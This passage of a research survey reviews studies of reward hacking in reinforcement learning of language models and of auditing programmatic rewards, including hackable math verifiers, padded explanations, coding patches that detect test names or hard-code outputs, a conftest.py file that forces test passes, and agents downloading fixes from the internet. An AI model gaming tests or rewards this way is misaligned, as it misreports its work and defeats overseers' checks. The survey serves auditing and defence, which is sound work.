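However, an auditor can't tell from the scores alone which cases are failures, so someone or something has to judge the answers. Calls to the judge were the main expense for Wang and colleagues, so they tested only one family of reward models. More seriously, the 3-in-a-million figure holds only for cases like those in the sample. An answer that makes up one in a billion of the auditor's samples can become the policy's usual answer after training, or it may never come up. Wang and colleagues note that a policy might not discover triple spaces at all, because they are so far from its normal writing.

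Better test cases therefore come from policies that are already being optimized for high scores. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting with at least two different policies, then either sampling many answers from each and keeping the highest-scoring ones, or briefly training each policy on the repaired reward. The auditor then measures length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. A policy can still exploit a feature that the auditor doesn't measure.

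## Training experiments with flawed rewards

Probing a reward shows which behaviour it scores too highly, and training a policy on that reward shows which of those mistakes the policy finds. To measure the damage, experimenters need a second measure of success that is not used in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Researchers have since run similar experiments with verifiers for mathematics, code and instruction following, and found that rewards written as rules can produce the same divergence.

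### Rules and models as judges of mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of verifier that both see a reference solution. A rule-based verifier applies hand-written rules to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. A model-based verifier is a language model that reads both and makes that decision.

The researchers first tested the verifiers on a fixed set of 8,000 answers. They used GPT-4o's labels as ground truth, and human annotators agreed closely with those labels on a sample. When three popular rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, because rules often fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The verifiers did worse on harder problems and on answers from stronger models. Adding a language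 model as a second judge raised the share of correct answers accepted from 84% to 92% on one dataset.

The remedy they tried is a hybrid. The rules judge every answer first, and the language model judges only what the rules reject. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each reward:

| Reward during training | Best average score on six mathematics tests | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | none seen |
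| Rules, then a general 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 | none seen |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6 | from about step 450 |

Fine-tuning improved the verifier's results on the fixed data. It accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and a larger share of its acceptances were right. During training, however, the policy learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The training reward jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply.

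The rules could not prevent this, because the hybrid rewards an answer if either judge accepts it. It therefore has all the false positives (wrong answers accepted) of both judges.

Huang and colleagues next tried 13 kinds of trick answer on a range of verifiers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted empty symbols such as "{" 29.5% of the time. The general model it was fine-tuned from accepted them 23.6% of the time, even though its own training run had shown no hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. If they are right, a training run without hacking is little evidence of what a stronger policy would do with the same reward.

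Learned verifiers also differed greatly. xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted empty symbols in only 0.2% of cases. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. It was also more accurate than the hacked verifier on the fixed data, so a verifier can be both accurate and robust. However, an auditor could not have told from the accuracy figures alone which of the accurate verifiers was safe.

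### A task where the true reward is computable

GPT-4o can make mistakes too, so the "truth" in that study is approximate. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A gate decides whether an AI agent may take an action such as sending an email. It looks at ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials, and applies the first rule that matches. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to list the gate's decision for each one.

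A language model with 4 billion parameters is given a case, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. To find out which features mattered, the program holds some of them fixed and tries every combination of values for the rest. If the decision never changes, the fixed features are sufficient. A sufficient set is a minimal reason for the decision if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

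The exact reward combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to a minimal reason, with recall R, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites:

```
reward = 2PR / (P + R)   (minus penalties for excess length or a wrong decision)
```

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven flawed versions of this reward. Before any training, they compared the versions by selection error, the probability that a flawed reward prefers the worse of two answers. For example, suppose the gate blocks an email, and the only minimal reason consists of three features. Answer A cites only two of them, while Answer B cites all three plus five irrelevant features.

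| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.375 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1 |
| Exact reward | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| "Sufficiency" reward: do the cited features settle the decision? | below 1 | 1 |
| "Decision only" reward: does the text state the right decision? | 1 | 1 |

The exact reward scores A higher than B. The sufficiency reward scores B higher, which counts as one error, and the decision-only reward ties them, which counts as half an error. The selection error is the average over many such pairs, so 0 means the flawed reward never misorders a pair and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient also compares the order of pairs, but it treats ties differently.

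The policy started with an exact reward of 0.731. After 150 training steps on each version, it scored as follows on cases from gates it had not trained on (two figures mean two runs):

| Reward during training | Selection error | Exact reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One of the gate's rules missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |
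| Related features lumped together | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random mistakes on 5% of features | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Random mistakes on 15% of features | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random mistakes on 30% of features | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |

In the first sufficiency run, the flawed reward was 0.940 while the exact reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, because the policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, and scored 1.00 on the sufficiency reward and 0.55 on the exact one. The explanations were no longer than usual, so a length check would have missed the padding. But the loophole is visible in the reward's definition, which subtracts nothing for irrelevant features, and Arunkumar and colleagues say they had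 predicted padding before the run.

The decision-only reward failed for a different reason. The training method samples eight explanations of the same case and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight usually got the same score, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

The version with a language model did no measurable harm, although it overrated explanations at the start and the researchers had informally expected reward hacking. This is limited evidence for learned rewards, because it comes from a single run and the language model only identified which features each explanation cited. The exact formula did the scoring, so the language model served as a learned labelling function for a symbolic reward.

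Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning how far the policy ends up below one trained on the exact reward:

```
damage ≈ b × (selection error) × (share of steps that teach something)
```

The constant b was 1.81 for rewards that score answers too high on average and 0.77 for those that score them too low. In the first sufficiency run, the model learned something from 54.7% of steps, so the formula predicts damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, close to the actual 0.204. The formula is less accurate for the decision-only reward, where it predicts 0.07 and the actual damage was 0.16.

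The constants did not replicate. With new training software and two base models, the sufficiency reward caused damage in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and b fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The researchers tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for the gap. The policy's starting skill did matter. For one model, a better start raised the damage from 0.017, which could be due to chance, to 0.087. Selection error therefore looks useful for spotting a dangerous reward, but not for predicting how much harm it will do.

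It also requires knowing which of two answers is really better. A program could determine that here but seldom can elsewhere. Even the exact formula did not penalise padding on five real access policies that the models had not seen. The model that had learned to pad got the highest average score on them, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for models trained on the exact reward, though the differences were within the margin of error.

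### Rewards that check only part of the task

A verifier can make every check correctly and still leave out most of what its designers wanted. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems in Prolog, a logic-based programming language, so that people could inspect each step of its reasoning. The basic reward gave credit for a correct final answer, Prolog syntax and the right format. A more detailed reward also gave credit for program structure and similarity to a reference program, and gave less credit to programs that simply stated the answer.

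In the table, a program has structure if it defines at least one rule or fact of its own and contains an arithmetic constraint. The model had up to 20 tries to produce a number.

| Instructions to the model | Reward | Correct answers | Programs with structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the reasoning steps | basic | 89.9% | 1.6% |
| Number the reasoning steps | richer | 83.7% | 89.6% |
| Review the reasoning before coding | basic | 88.5% | 1.3% |
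| Review the reasoning before coding | richer | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| Give every number a name in Prolog | basic | 66.9% | 94.7% |

The most accurate model reasoned in English and used Prolog for little more than the last calculation. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, and conclude that designers have to trade accuracy against auditability. The table supports the claim of reward hacking better than the claim of a trade-off, because when the model was told to review its reasoning, the richer reward produced structured programs and accuracy was less than one percentage point lower. However, the test of structure is easy to pass, and only 26% of those programs counted as similar to the reference solutions, so many may not show the reasoning an auditor would want to see.

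Something similar happens when developers train models to follow instructions. Code can check whether an answer contains exactly five numbers, but not whether the answer is good. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models on rewards of this kind in five settings. On average, the share of requests whose constraints the models met rose from 27% to 45%, but the quality of the answers, rated from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a released model, gave a good explanation when asked for one, but replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," when the request also required exactly five numbers.

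Yoon and colleagues recovered the lost quality by adding a small bonus for answers that the original model would be likely to give to the bare request. They had to cap the bonus because an uncapped one produced repeated phrases. With the cap, quality stayed at 4.6 and the models met the constraints 35% of the time, losing more than half of the original gain.

In both studies, the verifier's code was easy to read. An auditor who thought to ask what was missing could have seen that the code did not assess the reasoning or the content.

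### A preregistered test of leaky test suites

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea, suggested by these results, that models will exploit any gap they can find in the reward during training. Zhang fixed the main analyses before collecting the data, then trained models on 250 short Python tasks with one of two rewards. One reward used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang kept everything else the same and ran each version five times for 400 steps.

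Zhang then scored both groups on 292 new tasks with the larger kind of test suite. The models trained on the weak tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the margin that Zhang had set in advance. The other group had trained on the larger kind of suite, which should, if anything, have widened the gap.

The weak tests did reward bad code. In the first of three model families, 2,821 accepted programs failed the larger suite. Zhang audited all of them and found that about 48% were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as mistakes in the larger suite or time limits. The share judged wrong started at 69% and fell as the audit found more failures caused by the tests, which shows how hard it is to determine whether even short programs are correct.

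But the share of wrong programs among those accepted did not grow during training. Untrained models already made most of the same characteristic errors, so training seems to have preserved existing errors rather than added new ones. This is partly because a right and a wrong program in the same group get the same reward if both pass, so the training method doesn't favour either. It reinforces only wrong programs when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed.

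Zhang extended the training to 800 steps in two families and again found no growth, although in one of them a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the results don't rule out that larger models would learn to exploit the same tests.

It also offers auditors a method that takes little compute but requires someone to supply stronger tests. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and calculated what share of those that passed the weak tests failed the strong ones. Ranking tasks by this share closely matched where wrong programs later earned reward (a rank correlation of 0.80).

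### Why other studies find that hacking grows

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) found the opposite of Zhang's result on a task designed to be hackable. A small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

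*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes a wider split in the literature. It groups Zhang's work with that of Plesner and colleagues, who found that random verifier errors did little harm. On the other side, Khalifa and colleagues found that reinforcement learning amplified a trace of hacking from earlier training, and Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors delayed learning, halted it or made it collapse. Developers have also reported hacking in production training.

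Part of the disagreement comes from using the same name for different kinds of error. Zhang notes that Plesner and colleagues redrew their random errors on every attempt, so the errors average out, while a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. A per-feature error rate can also understate how many explanations are wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues misread each of ten features with a probability of 15%, which corrupted about 80% of the explanations (1 − 0.85^10). The outcome also depended on the training method, since the same 15% error rate made the policy collapse under an earlier, less stable method.

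*Wrong the Same Way* proposes that the number of tasks sharing an error matters more than the number of errors. The researchers trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The researchers kept the number of errors the same but varied how many problems shared a wrong answer.

Suppose the shared wrong answer is 97. The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so each problem where the verifier accepts 97 tends to make that answer more likely on the others too, and each problem where the verifier rejects it makes it less likely. Under simplifying assumptions, the balance tips towards 97 when

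```
(share of the network's 97s that fall on problems accepting 97) > (current pass rate)
```

where the left side also weights each problem by how strongly it influences the others. If the network passes half the time and gives 97 equally often everywhere, an error accepted on one problem shrinks and an error accepted on all 64 grows. As the pass rate rises, the bar rises with it.

Wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers before training. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When all problems shared the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, a change too small to distinguish from chance. With the sampling-based method that developers use for language models, the shared error clearly became dominant, and its share rose by 66 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the difference between shared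 and separate errors disappeared.

Li and colleagues' account, which they call a hypothesis, could reconcile the studies. The leaks in Zhang's test suites differ from task to task, while the hack studied by Khalifa and colleagues edits the test file and works on any task. The copied hint and the padded explanation also work on nearly every case. But Li and colleagues' network had about 100,000 parameters, the direction of the effect sometimes depended on the learning rate, and nobody has measured how widely the errors in the larger studies are shared. If their account is right, we would also expect Zhang's leaks to shrink, but in two of the three families they stayed level.

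How often the policy already uses the loophole probably also matters. In a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout when 10% of the accepted answers at the start were wrong. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

If the hypothesis is right, an auditor should look first for wrong answers that a reward accepts on every problem. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a verifier. Removing the shared error left the network 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. Readable rewards may therefore have an advantage, because a person can find a universal loophole such as a missing penalty for padding by reading the formula. No one could tell from the text of the hybrid mathematics reward that its neural part would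 accept "{".

### What training records cannot reveal

A rising reward is not enough to tell whether any of this is happening. Suppose a verifier never rejects correct work and accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of those accepted are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while q rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the reward rises but the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 38.5%.

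Moya and colleagues prove that better logging does not solve this. They compare two situations with the same verifier and the same policy, where every accepted answer is correct in one but some are wrong in the other. The rewards are identical, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same records. No monitor that relies on those records alone can tell the situations apart, and no automatic correction based on them can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking correct ones.

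Moya and colleagues address this by independently checking some or all of the accepted answers, then calculating which change to the policy would make the known wrong answers less likely. They remove any part of that change that would slow the growth in acceptance, and add the rest to the normal training update. On the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter. The checks were always right, but human auditors would make mistakes.

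The proof applies to both code and neural-network verifiers because it uses only their verdicts. It does not cover what people can learn by comparing a verifier's rules with the task they had in mind, which they can do only when the rules are readable.

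## Audits of programmatic rewards in use

People have audited programmatic rewards for coding agents at a larger scale than any other symbolic rewards. Most come from the history of real software projects. The agent receives a project's code and an issue describing a bug or a missing feature, and responds with a patch, a set of changes to the code. A hidden test suite, usually the one the project's programmers wrote for their own fix, then accepts or rejects the patch. The programmers' fix is the reference solution.

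SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, contains 500 tasks of this kind. It is a benchmark for comparing finished models, but many training environments use the same format, so audits of benchmarks also show what can go wrong in a reward.

### Attacking the tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from two Python projects. The procedure has four steps:

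1. An attacker, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, reads the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. It writes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the issue.
2. The benchmark's own software runs the tests on the patches that the attacker rated as likely to pass.
3. A script compares each passing patch with the reference solution line by line and discards copies.
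4. Another model writes a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The program runs once with the patch and twice with the reference solution, to exclude results that vary by chance. If any other result differs, the task counts as hackable.

The attacker's patches passed the tests on 14 tasks. On three of these, every passing patch matched the reference solution, apart from a trivial change of wording in one case. That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. Counting the other three as hackable gives 28.6%, the rate Rajan reported in the first version of the paper.

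Some of the wrong patches are blatant. One checked which functions were currently running and changed the program's behaviour only if it found the name of one of two tests. Another was supposed to convert any binary data but always returned the word "memoryview", the content the test used.

Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the reference solution and three times without it:

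| Attacker | Saw part of the reference solution | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | no | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row uses the same tests, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A low rate may mean that the tests are good or that the attacker is weak. A single run can also miss loopholes that the same attacker finds in another run. Each run of Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but the three runs together found 35, or 71%.

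The rates can also be too high because a patch that behaves differently from the reference solution may be a legitimate alternative. A person who read Sonnet 4's passing patches found clear hacks on only 8 of the 49 tasks. The last column therefore gives a stricter count.

Of the 91 passing patches written by the attacker that did not see the reference solution, 28 were the reference solution, and the attacker had labelled one of them "minimal true fix". It may have written the reference solution because a small fix can be the shortest patch that passes, but the model may also have memorised it. An audit that counted every pass as a hack would have reported these correct patches as loopholes.

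Published scores can't replace this check. Across 134 models, the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run had a pass rate 28.6 percentage points higher than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap seems to arise because tasks that an attacker can pass at all are also easier to pass honestly. When Rajan compared only tasks that the attacker could pass, the gap between hackable tasks and the rest was modest and appeared only with the three runs pooled.

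### What the tests had rewarded

To see what the tests had rewarded in ordinary agents, Rajan examined SWE-smith, a public collection that includes 5,016 runs used to fine-tune a coding model. Its creators kept each of these runs because the patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward.

Rajan tested 873 patches, drawn from 12 projects, whose text differed from the reference solution. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue describes. A model reviewed the second group and classified 60 patches as wrong (6.9% of the sample) and 91 as harmless, for example because they only changed the order of the output, and left 18 undecided. A second model classified 56 of the 60 as wrong, along with 32 others, so the share of the sample classified as wrong ranges from 6.4% (by both models) to 10.5% (by at least one).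 No person checked these classifications.

One of the wrong patches skipped the exact path that the test examined. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. A third removed security checks from a login service. In 15 of the harmless cases, though, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did, which shows that these two proxies for the intent can conflict.

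The same method gave 5.4% for a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% for a third, Open-SWE-Traces. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, the attacker could hack 9 of 112 tasks, but of the 1,344 passing patches from leading models, Rajan confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

*TestJack* (2026) reports much worse results. For each passing run, it writes new tests from the task's requirements, keeps those that the reference solution passes, and has a model review each failure. It refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks. Rajan reports that *TestJack*'s figure for DeepSWE was 43.5%, nearly 50 times Rajan's own.

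The two audits used different standards as well as covering different models and runs. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it differed from the reference solution on a stated requirement and three model reviews judged it wrong. Running two programs can prove that they behave differently, but someone still has to decide which differences matter, and these estimates depend heavily on that decision.

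### Repairing the tests

The obvious repair is to add a test that the wrong patch fails. The new test must also pass on the reference solution, or the reward will reject correct work. Rajan had a model write such tests and ran them on the reference solution. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. One of the failed tests required a function called `escape` to decode special characters in web pages, although its purpose is to encode them.

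A model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. It marked a new test as blocking a wrong patch 92 times. Running the tests could settle 61 of those verdicts, and it confirmed 31. In the cleanest comparison, the judge marked 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

Eight tasks are too few to compare repair methods. A later version of the procedure did much better by running every new test on both patches, producing working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

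Two of the audit scripts had bugs of their own, and neither reported an error. One read the wrong version of a results file, so some of the repairs targeted 20 patches, 19 of which were not the ones that had passed. The other applied the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway.

These audits were inexpensive. Model fees came to about $14 for the checks on SWE-bench Verified and $46 for the SWE-smith tests. Checking every pass as *TestJack* does takes more computation, but on three of its benchmarks a lighter version found 72.4% of the same refutations at 15.4% of the cost.

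### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to find those it handles wrongly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to three small verifiers, for mathematics answers, for tool calls (structured requests that an agent sends to other software) and for short Python functions. Ray gave each verifier realistic bugs, generated wrong answers, and then added one check at a time:

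| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted as each check is added |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | accepts the first number anywhere, 83% → requires a marked final answer, 23% → rejects contradictory answers, 23% → compares numbers tightly, 0% |
| Tool calls | checks only that required fields exist, 87% → checks the tool's name, 75% → checks the values, 37% → rejects extra fields, 25% → rejects duplicate fields, 12% → rejects surrounding text, 0% |
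| Code | accepts printed text as a result, 55% → requires returned values, 26% → adds hidden tests, 0% |

The code verifier also gained checks on function names and time limits, but there was nothing left for them to remove. Each step closes a known class of loophole without changing the others, unlike many edits to learned reward models. Running the verifier was still necessary to find out which checks mattered and that the contradiction check added nothing on these cases.

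The tasks were toy problems, such as simple arithmetic and reversing text, and Ray had planted the bugs. The zeros mean that the strict verifiers accepted none of the generated wrong answers, but this result provides little evidence about other answers.

Stricter checks can also reject legitimate formats. Ray ran two existing mathematics verifiers on 100 answers, 60 of which were wrong by the study's own rules. One verifier accepted 10 of the 60. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text but was not properly marked as the final answer. The stricter verifier accepted none of the 60, but it could not parse 24 answers, compared with 10 for the other.

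Neither tool's strictness led it to reject any of the 40 correct answers in this sample. Real models write in more varied formats, and the rule-based verifiers in Huang and colleagues' study rejected some correct answers for that reason. A third tool, which checks tool calls, accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it could not read any of them.

### The software around the tests

Even good tests don't protect a reward if the agent can change their results. SWE-bench applies the agent's patch inside a container, an isolated copy of a computer system, and then runs its tests there. The patch can add a file called `conftest.py`, which the testing program loads automatically. Nine lines in that file are enough to change every result to a pass.

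*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that searches for such flaws. A coding agent reads the benchmark's source code, finds where the grader handles anything the agent under test can influence, and looks for eight known kinds of flaw. It then has to produce a working exploit that earns a high score without solving the tasks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got nearly perfect scores on nine of them.

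One round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits. But when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again on the patched benchmarks, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of them. Further rounds brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. In some of the other benchmarks, the agent and the grader ran in the same process, and patches could not make up for the lack of separation. Blocking a known exploit is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is secure until someone has attacked the patched version.

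Other loopholes are specific to single tasks. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass the verifiers of 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. More than 40,000 attempts produced confirmed hacks of 331 tasks (about 18%), with rates from 13% to 24% across the five source collections. The most common trick was a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic. A model judge and manual spot checks confirmed the hacks, so the evidence for these rates is weaker than Rajan's execution-based comparisons.

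*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports on the same collections and describes automated repairs, in which one model attacks and another fixes. On the first level of KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics chips, the repairs stopped every attack the researchers tried. On Terminal Bench, they reduced the success rate of known exploits from 50% to 39%, and that of attacks without hints from 39% to 17%.

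### Tests that reject correct work

Auditors who start from failed attempts mostly find false negatives (correct work that the tests reject), whereas attackers find false positives. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. The most common flaw was that the tests required details the issue did not mention, such as a particular function name.

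The 138 tasks were chosen for being hard, so the figure doesn't apply to all 500, but at least 82 of the 500, or 16%, were flawed. Three experts had reviewed each task before publication to remove unfair tests. Evidently, reading a test suite does not reveal all the correct solutions it would reject, even when three experts read it.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Investigating agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark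 and the agents for 4.1%.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total. For 223 tasks, however, the only specific change was to grading files. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the problems that two automatic audits had flagged in 200 tasks, about two hours per task.

In one of those tasks, a program had to list installed applications. If an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test expected `Sample`, but the instruction implied `Sample.app`. The engineers added the missing rule to the instruction. To check such edits, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text alone. The edit was kept only if that solution passed.

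This check works well for showing that an instruction is sufficient, but it cannot show that the tests reject wrong work. The engineers discarded 33 tasks whose tests checked too little and repaired another by adding an assertion.

Rajan later attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks and hacked 23, confirming each hack with a new test that the reference solution passes and the hack fails. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but consisted only of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was a security option that blocked only the two inputs in the tests. On 35 more tasks, a patch passed the tests, but it remained unclear whether the patch was correct.

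### Auditing during training

The company General Reasoning trained the language model Avalon-M1 to work in teams of agents, using 147 environments with many kinds of programmatic reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report auditing these environments before training and every one to three days during it. Each round covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Software searched the records for suspicious commands and for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and the auditors reconstructed what the three best sessions in each environment had submitted.

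Over the course of the run they merged 305 fixes into the code of 114 environments. The main problems with the rewards were these:

| Problem | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| Feedback revealed answers or hidden tests | 60 |
| The grader misjudged work, or the task was broken | 34 |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The submission called an existing tool instead of doing the work | 15 |
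| The agent could recover the solution from files, project history or the network | 14 |

A careful reader could have found some of these in advance. One environment asked for a program that distinguishes valid from invalid cryptographic data. Its grader multiplied two rates:

```
score = (share of valid cases accepted) × (share of invalid cases rejected)
```

A program that accepts everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, as it should, but one that flips a coin for each case scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a quarter of the maximum. Zarov and colleagues calculated that the coin-flipping program would earn about 12,200 points, eight times as many as their partial reference solution. If the grader instead added the two rates and subtracted 1, both programs would score 0.

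Other loopholes were harder to foresee. In one task, agents had to write a C compiler and could see the test programs. The designers expected someone to store the right outputs in a table, so they also graded each compiler on altered copies of the programs. But the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing. One agent took outputs from a standard compiler on the same machine and stored them in a table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. Deeper alterations defeated 98.6% of its entries.

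When the developers closed one route, the agents often took another. After the developers removed the fix from the project history in one environment, agents downloaded it from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Some of the checks added during hardening also blocked honest work.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many kinds of flaw were first found during training rather than in code review. The drawback of finding a loophole this way is that the policy has already been rewarded for exploiting it.

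### What source access added

Dan and colleagues audited the same tasks twice, which allows a rough comparison of reading tasks with running them. In the first audit, a model read each task's instruction, tests and reference solution without executing anything, and a person reviewed what it flagged. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the second, a model examined the failed attempts of four agent setups and flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first audit had missed. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often those claiming that the instruction gave away the solution.

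Source code also helps attackers. In Rajan's attacks on two recent Terminal-Bench releases, only an attacker that had read the verifier's code succeeded, on 2 of 62 tasks in one release and 1 of 67 in the other. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) deliberately uses this advantage by letting its attacker read the verifier's code, but not change it, and attack again after every repair. Rajan reports that the method lowered the success rate of a strong attacker, Claude Opus 5, from 69.9% to 12.1%.

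An auditor can use much of this procedure on a learned reward model. Attacking the reward, running it on the results and comparing them with known good answers don't require readable source code. Readable source lets an auditor form suspicions before any attack and find the specific line to change afterwards. In these audits, however, reading the source seldom settled whether a suspicion was right, and auditors usually had to run the code or rely on human judgment to find out.

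### When no correct answer is known

Most of the firmest results above depend on a reference solution. Many tasks have none, and auditors have used several substitutes.

The simplest check is to submit work that is known to be worthless. BenchJack's exploits solve nothing, so any reward they earn is a mistake, whatever the right answer may be. Zarov and colleagues similarly require that empty, constant and always-failing submissions score about zero. These checks are easy to run and reliable, but they can't detect when a half-finished solution earns full reward. An auditor who has one good output can also damage it deliberately and see whether the grader still accepts it. Rajan found that 5 of 40 graders for scientific tasks accepted damaged results.

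*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes, such as a solution file that the agent is not supposed to use. Software can then detect with certainty whether an agent exploited one. This measures how readily an agent cheats, but it detects only the use of planted loopholes, so it reveals little about the ones that the designers left by accident.

A slower, stricter check can also replace the reference solution. Running it on every answer during training may be impractical, so *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which answers to check. Here too, training reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so a wrong answer that passes is reinforced most when few others in its group pass. In a group of 16, its weight in the policy update is 3.75 if it is the only answer to pass and 0.56 if twelve pass.

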